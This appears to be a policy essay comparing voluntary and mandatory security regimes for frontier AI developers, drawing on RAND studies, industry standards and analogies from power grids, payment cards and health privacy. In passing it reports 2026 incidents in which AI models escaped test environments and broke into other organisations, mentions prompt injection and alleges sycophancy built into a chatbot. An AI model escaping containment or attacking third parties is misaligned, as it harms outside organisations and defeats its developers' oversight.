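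Lawsuits also have limits, whatever the harm. They usually come after someone has been hurt. The October suits rely heavily on what OpenAI told the public about safety, so a company that promised less might be harder to sue for deception. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included stronger child-safety measures for Facebook and Instagram. The measures did not apply to its competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI now asks for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is close to asking for general rules. Where existing law does solve the problem, that is a reason not to pass new statutes, but the protection still comes from law rather than security practice.

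### The dispute over what AI security should protect

Some people in AI security object that others are mistaking the protection of laboratories for the security of the technology. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from manipulation, using AI to attack or defend computers, or stopping foreign states from stealing frontier models. These critics fear that concern about theft, especially by China, is crowding out work on manipulation. Stronger protection of a developer's weights does little for a bank if customers can manipulate its chatbot into revealing each other's data. As with prompt injection, this weakness may have no simple patch. The model may need new instructions or retraining, or the bank may have to accept the risk.

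The complaint that security work emphasizes protecting laboratories over protecting the public is fair. RAND's security levels and Nevo's proposed national sprint concentrate on frontier developers, and the SL5 design is for a model that the public would never use. But securing laboratories also protects the public from stolen models without safeguards, and governments have issued guidance on data poisoning and prompt injection.

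The critics also worry that once governments treat AI as a national security asset, they will accept measures they would otherwise reject. In the 1990s US officials wanted built-in access to encrypted messages, which criminals could have exploited too. Leicht sees a similar danger in plans to classify the government's decisions about which models count as frontier models, since outsiders couldn't check the reasoning. Leicht would keep civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators involved. Evaluators may also measure things that an intelligence agency has little reason to study. Gray Swan, for example, tests models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The states accuse OpenAI of building something similar into ChatGPT.

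## How security standards work without a statute

A security control can prevent harm only if a company decides to pay for it. When no law requires the control, the company needs another reason, such as protecting its own property, keeping its customers, selling to the government, getting insurance or preserving its reputation. Each reason leads companies to adopt some controls and neglect others.

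### Reasons to comply without a law

The simplest reason for a company to follow security standards without a statute is self-protection. A frontier developer loses money if someone steals its weights, so it will pay for guards, encryption and access control without anyone inspecting it. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), argues that competition weakens even this motive. If a company believes its rivals are skimping on security, it may see its own precautions as a cost that lets them get ahead.

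Customers can write security rules into their contracts. A bank that buys access to a model can demand encryption, yearly audits and prompt notice of any breach, and can leave or sue if the supplier fails to meet these terms. Buyers or partners with enough power can bind a whole industry this way, as the card companies do with shops that take card payments. But a contract protects the people who sign it, so the bank has no reason to pay for a sandbox that protects a third party such as Hugging Face from the supplier's experiments.

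The US government can set terms for everyone who sells to it. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, can suspend a provider that falls out of compliance, which shuts the provider out of federal work. Setting these terms requires procurement rules but no new act of Congress. However, the terms affect only companies that want federal business, and the government has to keep up with applications. According to Mitch and colleagues, FedRAMP struggled to keep up, and some agencies avoided the delays by using unapproved services.

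Before insuring a company against breaches, an insurer can check whether the company uses multifactor authentication and keeps offline backups, and can charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. This works best for common losses such as ransomware, for which insurers have years of claims data. They have almost no such data for stolen frontier weights or AI agents that attack third parties, so any price would be partly a guess. Policies also cap the payout and commonly exclude war, and some exclude other attacks by states. Insurance therefore gives a company little reason to prepare for the most capable attackers.

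Reputation matters because a buyer usually can't inspect a supplier's data centre. A certificate from an outside auditor lets many buyers rely on one inspection, and lets a careful company distinguish itself from a careless one. Mitch and colleagues think that the threat of bad publicity works best in fields such as health care and finance, where people care about trust and can take their business elsewhere or sue. The threat also depends on outsiders finding out about security failures. For more than six months, Anthropic's earliest test-environment breach did no harm to its reputation because nobody knew about it.

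### How much a company would choose to spend

The Gordon–Loeb model, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, is a standard way to work out how much a company should spend on security. It also shows why a sensible company may spend too little from everyone else's point of view. In one simple version, the company chooses the spending z that makes this total as small as possible:

expected cost = vL ÷ (αz + 1) + z

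Here v is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing, L is the loss from a breach, and α is the effectiveness of spending. The first term is the expected loss that remains after the company has spent z. It falls as z rises, but each extra million achieves less than the one before. The total is lowest when one more dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

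z = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α

Suppose that v is 0.2 and α is 0.1 per $1 million, so that the first $10 million of spending halves the risk from 20% to 10%. These figures and the results based on them are illustrative.

| Loss taken into account | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Nothing | 20% |
| $1 billion | About $35 million | 4.5% |
| $10 billion | About $131 million | 1.4% |

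If a breach would cost the company $1 billion, it spends only $35 million on security. If the same breach would cost society as a whole $10 billion, the company should spend $131 million. The extra spending of about $97 million would reduce society's expected losses by about $306 million, but the company would receive only a tenth of that benefit. The $50 million case resembles the problem with test environments, where the developer's own loss from an escape may be too small to justify any spending on isolation.

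By the same formula, the company would be about $66 million worse off if it raised its security spending from $35 million to $131 million, even after counting the breaches it avoided. A purchasing rule could make up for this loss by limiting a government contract to companies that met the higher standard, if the contract were worth more than $66 million in profit and the government could tell which companies complied.

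Nobody knows the real values of v, L and α for a frontier developer. The formula also treats security as a single thing a company can buy by the dollar, when it consists of many separate defences. It assumes a fixed chance of attack, although real attackers look for weak targets and adapt to defences. It leaves out competitors and slower research, which may cost an AI company more than the security equipment does. It also leaves out bankruptcy, although a start-up that would fail after losing $1 billion has no further reason to fear losing $10 billion.

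### What the main standards check

Buyers and insurers can reward good security only if they can recognise it. In 2026, companies and their customers had four main instruments to choose from.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays (unfinished) | Specific security controls for five uses of AI | Nobody, unless a customer or agency arranges it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's process for managing AI risks | An outside certification body |
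| AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives in 18 areas | The company, with outside checks at higher levels |
| Companies' own frameworks | Whatever the company has promised | Mostly the company |

An overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes five planned uses: chatbots and other generative systems, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. A January outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes a control that applies least privilege to services, models and data pipelines as well as to users. Other candidate controls include recording where data came from, stopping data from leaving the network and keeping test environments separate. The overlays assume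 that a company already has NIST's standard controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm, so they are not a suitable starting point for a company with weak security.

NIST planned to publish its first full draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, but on 20 October the project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The main change was a new name, because a September executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The first overlay will cover predictive systems, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down or screens job applicants. The overlays for AI developers and agents, which are the most relevant to the 2026 breaches, are planned last.

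Even when the overlays are complete, NIST says, companies will be free to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. A voluntary document can still gain some force through existing law. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that a related NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, could become the benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and people suing a company use to judge whether it took enough care.

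ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an outside body can certify a company against it. The auditor looks at how the company identifies AI risks, who is responsible for them and how it reviews its decisions. Google Cloud, which is certified, acknowledges in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. According to BSI, a certifier, ISO/IEC 42001 deals with matters such as bias, transparency and effects on society, while ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that Sherman recommends for data, deals with security risks. A customer worried about stolen data should therefore ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate too, and check which systems each certificate covers. A separate standard sets requirements for the certifiers' competence and impartiality, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

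Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. CEPA considers the certificate valuable to nervous corporate customers as evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI, but not as a guarantee that nobody can misuse its models. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, about a year before the earliest of its four test-environment breaches. The certificate didn't prove that Anthropic's tests were secure, but the auditor wasn't necessarily wrong to grant it, since a company can have a sound process for managing risks and still miss an open connection on a contractor's network.

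The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which is much closer to a checklist. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells model developers to get an independent assessment at least once a year and keep a plan for fixing any problems it finds. Companies can record their results in a public registry. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk have made submissions, and describes two levels. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. Level 2 also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire score from an automated service that the Alliance says is driven by AI.

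A Level 2 entry therefore means that people have audited the company's management process and software has graded its description of its controls, but not necessarily that anyone has tried to break in. The alliance also offers a certification in which auditors extend an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit to AI. *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives auditors a scale for judging how effectively a company carries out its controls. A customer should learn more from that assessment than from a questionnaire.

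Frontier developers also write their own security frameworks. Mitch and colleagues note that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on different standards, set different thresholds for adding protection and commit the companies to different controls. A company can adapt its framework quickly as its models change, but it can weaken its requirements just as quickly. Outsiders also can't easily compare one company's framework with a competitor's.

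Some important controls have no detailed standard. The RAND researchers compared the 126 measures in levels SL2 to SL4 of RAND's scale with five established standards and guides. The measures without a detailed standard included monitoring access to weights, limiting outgoing data, using several independent layers of security, and vetting investors. A company could comply with all five documents and still lack these protections.

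### What a working regime needs

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in US security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, defence contractors and other sensitive industries. They concluded that a regime needs four elements, and that weakness in any of them lowers compliance and creates more gaps in security.

- **Leadership and capacity.** Someone needs the authority, money and expertise to run the regime. This can be a government agency, an industry body or a combination of the two.
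- **Security requirements.** A rule can prescribe a particular measure, such as a fence, or a result, such as keeping intruders out. Exact rules are easier to check but encourage companies to tick boxes. Rules about results suit a wider range of companies, but someone has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough.
- **Verification.** Self-assessment is not enough. The Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own compliance, and a 2019 audit found some without multifactor authentication.
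- **Enforcement.** The overseer can impose a penalty, withdraw a benefit or publish the failure. In practice overseers punish rarely and mostly use the threat to get problems fixed.

The voluntary instruments for AI are strongest on requirements and weakest on enforcement. They include some verification, but a company that fails an audit mainly risks losing a certificate it chose to apply for. The small number of frontier AI developers is a practical advantage, because an overseer could get to know each of them. The US health-privacy regulator, by contrast, has to watch over more than a million organisations.

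### RAND's four options

The study then sets out four ways to improve security at frontier developers and rates each of them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

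Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would sort developers into tiers by the computing power they use for training. In the RAND researchers' example, the strictest tier starts at 10^26 operations, or roughly what 100,000 H100 chips could do in 30 days at 40% of capacity. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and those in the strictest tier would face break-in tests by government experts. The regulator could fine a company or halt its training runs.

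Authorisation for federal use would work through procurement rules and an extension of FedRAMP. A developer would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and receive approval for a set period, perhaps two years. The requirements would depend on the sensitivity of the government's data. For Secret and Top Secret data, they would match SL5, which RAND itself had judged out of reach the year before. Until developers can meet SL5, the government would have to approve none of them for that data or accept weaker security than it requires.

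Companies could choose whether to join an industry-led certification scheme, but members would have to follow its rules. A consortium would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Members that didn't fix their problems would lose certification, and the consortium would announce this publicly. Strict rules might put companies off joining. The advantage of involving developers is that they know which measures give the most protection for their cost, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them.

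Under self-regulation with government help, government experts would test companies' defences, share intelligence about attackers and help vet staff, but companies would not have to meet a common standard. Some of this help would be hard to buy elsewhere. A CISA team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency to test its defences, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. But government teams were already in short supply before CISA lost some of its testers in 2025.

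These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They found too little public data on companies' security under existing regimes to draw a firm conclusion about which approach gives the best security. They also interviewed only 17 people, few of whom currently worked at AI companies. The "high" rating for government enforcement applies to a regulator with enough staff, money and legal power. An underfunded regulator might achieve less than a strict industry body, and the researchers warn that government may lack the expertise to keep up. The burden ratings are also rough, since the researchers elsewhere describe the burden of industry-led certification as moderate.

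The order of the options is still plausible. The Gordon–Loeb arithmetic supports it, because the options that depend most on a company's own interests do the least for outsiders. The researchers think the choice should depend on how dangerous AI is and how far market incentives already deal with the danger, so someone who expects catastrophic risks has reason to accept the heavier burden.

### Hassabis's standards body

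Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the industry-led option in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a US standards body that the government would oversee and industry would mostly fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, whatever country they come from, and would exempt all models below the threshold.

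Developers would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the US only if it passed. The body would initially consult developers about the tests but later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass.

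Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea. This support is evidence that some large developers would accept outside testing, but companies that help design and fund a watchdog also gain influence over it.

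Hassabis models his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers. FINRA is a poor example of regulation without a statute, because US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The later stage of Hassabis's plan would also need legal force, since a private body can't by itself keep a foreign company's model off the American market.

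The plan also concentrates on releases, so it would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. Hassabis wants frontier developers to have strong internal cybersecurity and to vet key staff, but the body would only encourage this at first. Adding a duty to secure tests would fix much of the problem if the body also had inspectors and could impose penalties.

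A few weeks earlier, AI companies had made a similar proposal to G7 leaders, offering to share some oversight duties with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to agree if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable.

### Private certifiers in exchange for legal protection

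*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different incentive for companies to join. Private certifiers, authorised and overseen by the government, would check whether a developer met a heightened standard of care. A developer that opted in would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over what its users did with its models. It could still be sued under consumer-protection and civil-rights law, so the protection would not by itself stop suits like those the eight states brought against OpenAI in October.

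Several certifiers would compete on price, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball prefers this to a single regulator because nobody yet knows which approach works best, and a central agency would probably adapt too slowly. However, developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government being able to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one.

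Ball also wants certifiers to oversee companies instead of individual models. Developers now update models almost weekly, and thresholds based on a model's characteristics can miss new kinds of system, as some did when reasoning models appeared. A certifier responsible for the whole company could examine its research practices and the models it uses only internally. It could have looked at OpenAI's tests, which Hassabis's review of releases would probably have missed. It could also pass safety information between competitors, who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly.

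But the legal protection would cover misuse by users, and no user caused the Hugging Face attack, so the offer would give a developer no direct reason to isolate its tests unless the certifier made isolation a condition of joining.

Ball's proposal is voluntary for developers, but it needs a statute to create the legal protection it offers them. Few developers will join if courts rarely hold them responsible for their users' actions, because the protection would then be worth little. If courts often hold them responsible, many will join, and a lax certifier could then leave people harmed by a user with no claim against the developer and little extra safety in return.

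## The record of voluntary security

The bodies that Hassabis and Ball propose do not exist yet, but AI companies have made voluntary security promises since 2023, and other industries have relied on voluntary standards for decades.

### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, reward outsiders who report flaws and protect model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well the 16 companies kept these promises.

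The researchers turned the commitments into 30 pass-or-fail indicators. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers counted only what companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many passed only because they made no models of that kind.

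Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which had three indicators.

| Company | Keeps weights in a secure environment | Has a programme to detect insider threats | Limits access to staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Palantir (disputed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
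| The other ten | No | No | No |

The paper, last revised in September 2025, gives the average score for weight security as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The detailed scores give Palantir all three points, which produces the 22.9% average. But according to the text, eleven companies scored zero and the top score was 66.7%, shared by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That can be true only if Palantir scored zero, which makes the average 17%. The result is poor either way, but the 22.9% average is inconsistent with a top score of 66.7%.

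A "no" in the table means the researchers found no public statement, so a company with strong but secret defences would score zero. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since a detailed description of their defences could help an attacker. Anthropic got no point for limiting access, but it described its controls for protecting weights in May 2025, five months after the cut-off. Some zeros mean little because the company largely didn't develop models. The scores can also be too high, since a company could earn a point by describing a policy that its staff ignore.

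Wang and colleagues reply that companies could disclose more without weakening their security, because at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators. That is a fair answer for a statement such as "we have an insider-threat programme", from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. They also blame the vagueness of the commitments. For example, the White House never defined what would count as "protecting children", so nobody can show whether a company has kept that promise.

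In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters of the commitments say that voluntary promises are faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. The speed is a real advantage, but the flexibility means that a company can technically keep a promise while doing very little if the promise has no deadline and no test.

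In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations, even though the two companies had the best overall scores. None of the 30 indicators covered the isolation of tests, so the companies could have met all of them and still had the breaches. The scores also can't show whether lower-ranked companies had fewer incidents or just found and disclosed fewer. The pledge that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides for independent audits. These could make up for the main weakness of the 2023 commitments if the auditors can examine test environments and publish what they find.

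### Forty years of the electric grid

In November 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led the industry to set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Mitch and colleagues explain that the industry needed common rules because utilities share electricity when demand is high, so one that neglects its equipment can cause its neighbours' systems to fail.

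This gave utilities a stronger interest in each other's reliability than AI companies have in each other's security. Even so, some utilities didn't fully follow the standards, and NERC had no power to enforce them. In August 2003, the grid's largest blackout affected about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where power lines touched overgrown trees, and investigators found that the local utility had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards.

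NERC itself had been asking Congress for legal backing. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards mandatory and allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke them, adding the enforcement that the voluntary scheme had lacked. The industry still drafts the standards, so they draw on its engineers' expertise, but they become binding only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

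Nobody knows how many blackouts the voluntary rules prevented between 1965 and 2005, so their record may be better than it looks. A 2019 government review also found that even the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards didn't fully address all the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. But the organisation with the most experience of running voluntary rules asked for a law, which is strong evidence against relying on such rules alone.

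### Payment cards

Payment cards are the best example of security without a statute. In 2004, after widespread fraud, the card companies created a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 requirements cover areas such as network access and testing. Shops, banks and payment processors all handle the same kind of data, so the standard can be very specific. A company that can't meet a requirement as written may use another measure if it shows that the alternative achieves the same objective.

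The standard has also kept up with technology. Version 4.0 took effect in April 2024, with full compliance required by March 2025. According to Verizon, the industry updated the standard 11 times in its first 21 years. Few legislatures revise a statute that often, which supports the claim that industry can adapt faster than government.

Companies were slow to comply, though. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reports that only 11.1% of the companies Verizon surveyed met every requirement in 2013, up from 7.5% the year before. According to eWeek, Verizon's 2018 report put full compliance at 77.8% in IT services, 56.3% in retail and 38.5% in hospitality. Verizon sells compliance services and studied companies it had dealings with, so these figures may not represent the whole industry. The improvement is large enough to suggest that the standard changed behaviour,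 but it took well over a decade.

Verizon found that only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed breach of card data had been meeting the requirement to track and monitor access. This is consistent with the controls working, but showing that they work would require the same figure for similar companies that had no breach.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with deliberate flaws and had six scanning services examine it. Five of the six didn't follow the industry's own scanning guidelines, and all six would have certified shops that remained vulnerable. Of the 1,203 real shopping sites the researchers then checked, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. Mitch and colleagues conclude that some companies received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses.

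Part of the problem may be that the shop chooses and pays the scanning service. A strict service gives the shop extra work, so shops have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Developers choosing among Ball's competing certifiers might have the same preference.

PCI DSS is also less voluntary than it sounds, because a shop that wants to accept cards must sign a contract that requires compliance, and most shops can't afford to refuse cards. The card companies bear some of the cost of fraud, so they have a reason to enforce the requirement. This shows that an industry can enforce security without a statute when a few companies control something everyone else needs and lose money when security fails.

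### Britain's code for smart devices

The British government tried a voluntary code of practice for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and thermostats, before it legislated. The first three of the code's 13 guidelines, published in October 2018, asked manufacturers to stop using the same default password on every device, to give people a public contact for reporting security flaws, and to keep software updated.

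The public contact is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that roughly one in ten manufacturers had a public policy for receiving such reports in 2018 and roughly one in five in 2020. Uptake had roughly doubled, but about four-fifths of manufacturers still had no policy, though one costs very little. The surveys covered manufacturers around the world, many of which may never have read the British code, and they didn't measure passwords or updates. Even so, the results give little support for relying on a voluntary code, because more expensive controls would presumably spread more slowly.

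Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security duties took effect in April 2024. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* points out that the act, like the American pledge on software security, aims to get rid of default passwords. Unlike the pledge, the act is binding and applies to smart devices. It also requires manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws. It is weaker than the code on updates, since manufacturers only have to tell buyers how long security updates will continue. The code was still useful because it gave Parliament a short list of measures that manufacturers already knew. Supporters of the White House commitments have this kind of prototype in mind.

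Large German companies offer a rough comparison. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2023 and again as new EU cybersecurity rules approached. The number with a programme for receiving reports of security flaws rose from 19 to 29, and the number with a security.txt file, which tells researchers whom to contact through a company's website, rose from 10 to 35. Only three companies had neither at the second check.

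The rise is much faster than among device manufacturers, and its timing suggests that the approaching rules contributed to it. But these are some of the richest companies in Germany, and nobody measured a similar group that expected no new law. Attacks also became more prominent during those years, which could have persuaded companies to act even without new rules.

### The Secure by Design pledge

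In May 2024 the US agency CISA invited makers of business software to sign a pledge with seven goals, including wider use of multifactor authentication, fewer default passwords and quicker installation of fixes by customers. Companies that signed promised a good-faith effort over one year. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, the promise isn't legally binding, and the agency neither enforces nor verifies it.

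CISA's Secure by Design pledge had 68 signatories on the first day and 248 about six months later. CISA's undated list, *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, has 267 names, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, from the security vendor Bright Defense, gives a count of 367 by mid-2026. Signing requires almost nothing of a company, so these numbers are weak evidence of security.

The companies' own reports are more informative. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* describes what five large companies said they had done in the first six months. Amazon's cloud business said that since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multifactor authentication for the first time. Microsoft began requiring it for users of several cloud services. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices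 and said that customers were installing more fixes as a result. Together, these changes probably prevented some break-ins.

It is much less clear how many of these improvements the pledge caused. Amazon said it was already "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed, and its count of new enrolments starts the month before. Fortinet had already met many of the goals. Companies planning these improvements anyway had the most to gain by signing. To isolate the pledge's effect, someone would have to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after May 2024.

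Most signatories had published little by the halfway point. In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the programme, said that perhaps 15 reports showed measurable progress. That was more than he had expected, and companies had at least six months left. Later, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. The page is undated and may be incomplete, but it was the agency's main means of holding companies to account. CISA had decided not to remove companies that made no progress, reasoning that customers would notice the missing reports. This works only if customers check a government web page before they buy software and the agency keeps the page up to date.

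The pledge was also weaker than CISA had wanted. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry executives resisted the firmer commitments in the agency's original plan, and companies complained that CISA was trying to regulate them. By 2025 all three senior advisers who had led the programme had left, and its future was in doubt. CSC 2.0 (2026), a project that tracks the recommendations of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, describes wider damage from the lack of stable leadership at CISA and other agencies. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully implemented had since lost that status. A voluntary programme is particularly easy to abandon because no law obliges the agency to continue it.

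Jen Easterly, CISA's director when the pledge began, compared it to the campaign for safer cars in the 1960s. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, she also gave the best evidence that software companies needed outside pressure. In 2007 the research organisation MITRE named 13 "unforgivable" software defects, all of them preventable. Ten were still on its list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2024, so 17 years of established practice had not eliminated them. The comparison with cars supports the case for regulation, though, because American cars got seat belts as standard equipment after Congress passed a safety law in 1966 and the government required them.

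### Mandatory rules that nobody enforces

A law may not work better than voluntary security if the government doesn't enforce it. US law has long required hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to protect patients' electronic records. At first, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards.

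HHS reports that its 2016–2017 round of audits covered 166 health organisations and 41 of their business partners, or about one in 4,800 if the law covers a million organisations. The auditors checked only 8 of the 180 requirements in their protocol, according to Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024), and had done no more audits by November 2024. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was once as low as 60. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog finds gaps in HHS health data privacy audits* (2024), the regulator blamed its small budget and Congress's failure to increase it.

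A simple calculation shows why this matters. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is larger than the cost it avoids by cheating, so the fine has to exceed

cost avoided ÷ chance of being caught

If skipping a control saves $10,000 and the chance of being caught is one in 4,800, the fine must exceed $48 million to deter a hospital on financial grounds alone. The actual chance is higher because complaints and reported breaches also lead to investigations. Most hospitals have other reasons to protect patients, but the audits themselves can't have been much of a deterrent.

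Between 2018 and 2023, reports of breaches affecting more than 500 records rose by 102%, and reports of hacking rose by 239%, according to Medical Economics' *How health care providers can stay compliant with HIPAA audit changes*. HIPAA may still have improved security, since attackers became more active everywhere. These figures exist because the law required organisations to report breaches, and nobody has comparable figures for AI companies.

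The American rules for chemical plants had a different weakness. The government wanted to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of one. The rules set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and each high-risk plant chose its own measures and submitted a security plan for officials to review. Many people recommend a similar approach for AI, because goals should go out of date more slowly than technical instructions.

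The guidance on meeting the goals still went out of date. A 2020 government review, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that officials hadn't reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade and that some plants no longer found it relevant. In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, so CISA could no longer enforce it. The card industry, with no statute, revised its standard repeatedly over the same period. Burlison's worry about slow regulation is therefore well founded, and it applies to agency guidance as well as statutes.

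### What the comparisons can show about AI

These cases can't show whether mandatory rules produce better security. They are few, the industries weren't randomly assigned to one approach or the other, and each case measures success differently. Legislators also tend to act after voluntary measures have failed, so binding rules end up in the industries with the hardest problems. A higher number of incidents in those industries may be due more to the problems than to the rules.

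The evidence against self-assessment is stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing industries. Auditors found that it had failed among both health organisations and defence contractors. Outside checks can also be lax, as the card scanners' were. An AI company's statement that it follows a standard therefore deserves limited trust until a competent outsider has looked for failures.

Inspection should deter violations more effectively than it did in health care because there are few frontier developers. If ten companies build frontier models and inspectors visit five of them each year, a company that neglects a control has at most a 50% chance of being caught that year. At a 50% chance, by the formula above, a fine of twice the cost avoided would be enough to deter neglect. The inspectors would need much more technical skill than someone checking a clinic's records, but the government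 would need only dozens of them rather than thousands.

A counterpart to the card companies is harder to find in AI. Frontier developers depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, which could in principle make good security a condition of sale. But several of the cloud companies build frontier models themselves or own stakes in companies that do. They also wouldn't bear most of the harm if a customer's model attacked a third party, whereas card companies lose money to fraud. The grid is a closer parallel because its failures also harm outsiders, and its voluntary scheme didn't achieve full compliance.

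Failures in AI may also be harder to detect. People notice a blackout, and card fraud appears on a bank statement. Stolen model weights may leave no obvious trace, and some of the 2026 breaches went unnoticed for months. An industry that improves in response to known failures will improve slowly if most stay hidden. This is a reason to require incident reporting, even for someone who doubts the value of detailed security rules.

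The relevance of the grid's history depends on how bad the first large AI failure might be. Congress could wait until after the 2003 blackout to legislate because the power came back within days. If AI accidents would be similarly recoverable, it is reasonable to give voluntary practice more time and legislate if it fails. There is much less reason to wait for such a failure if a stolen or escaped model could cause irreversible harm.

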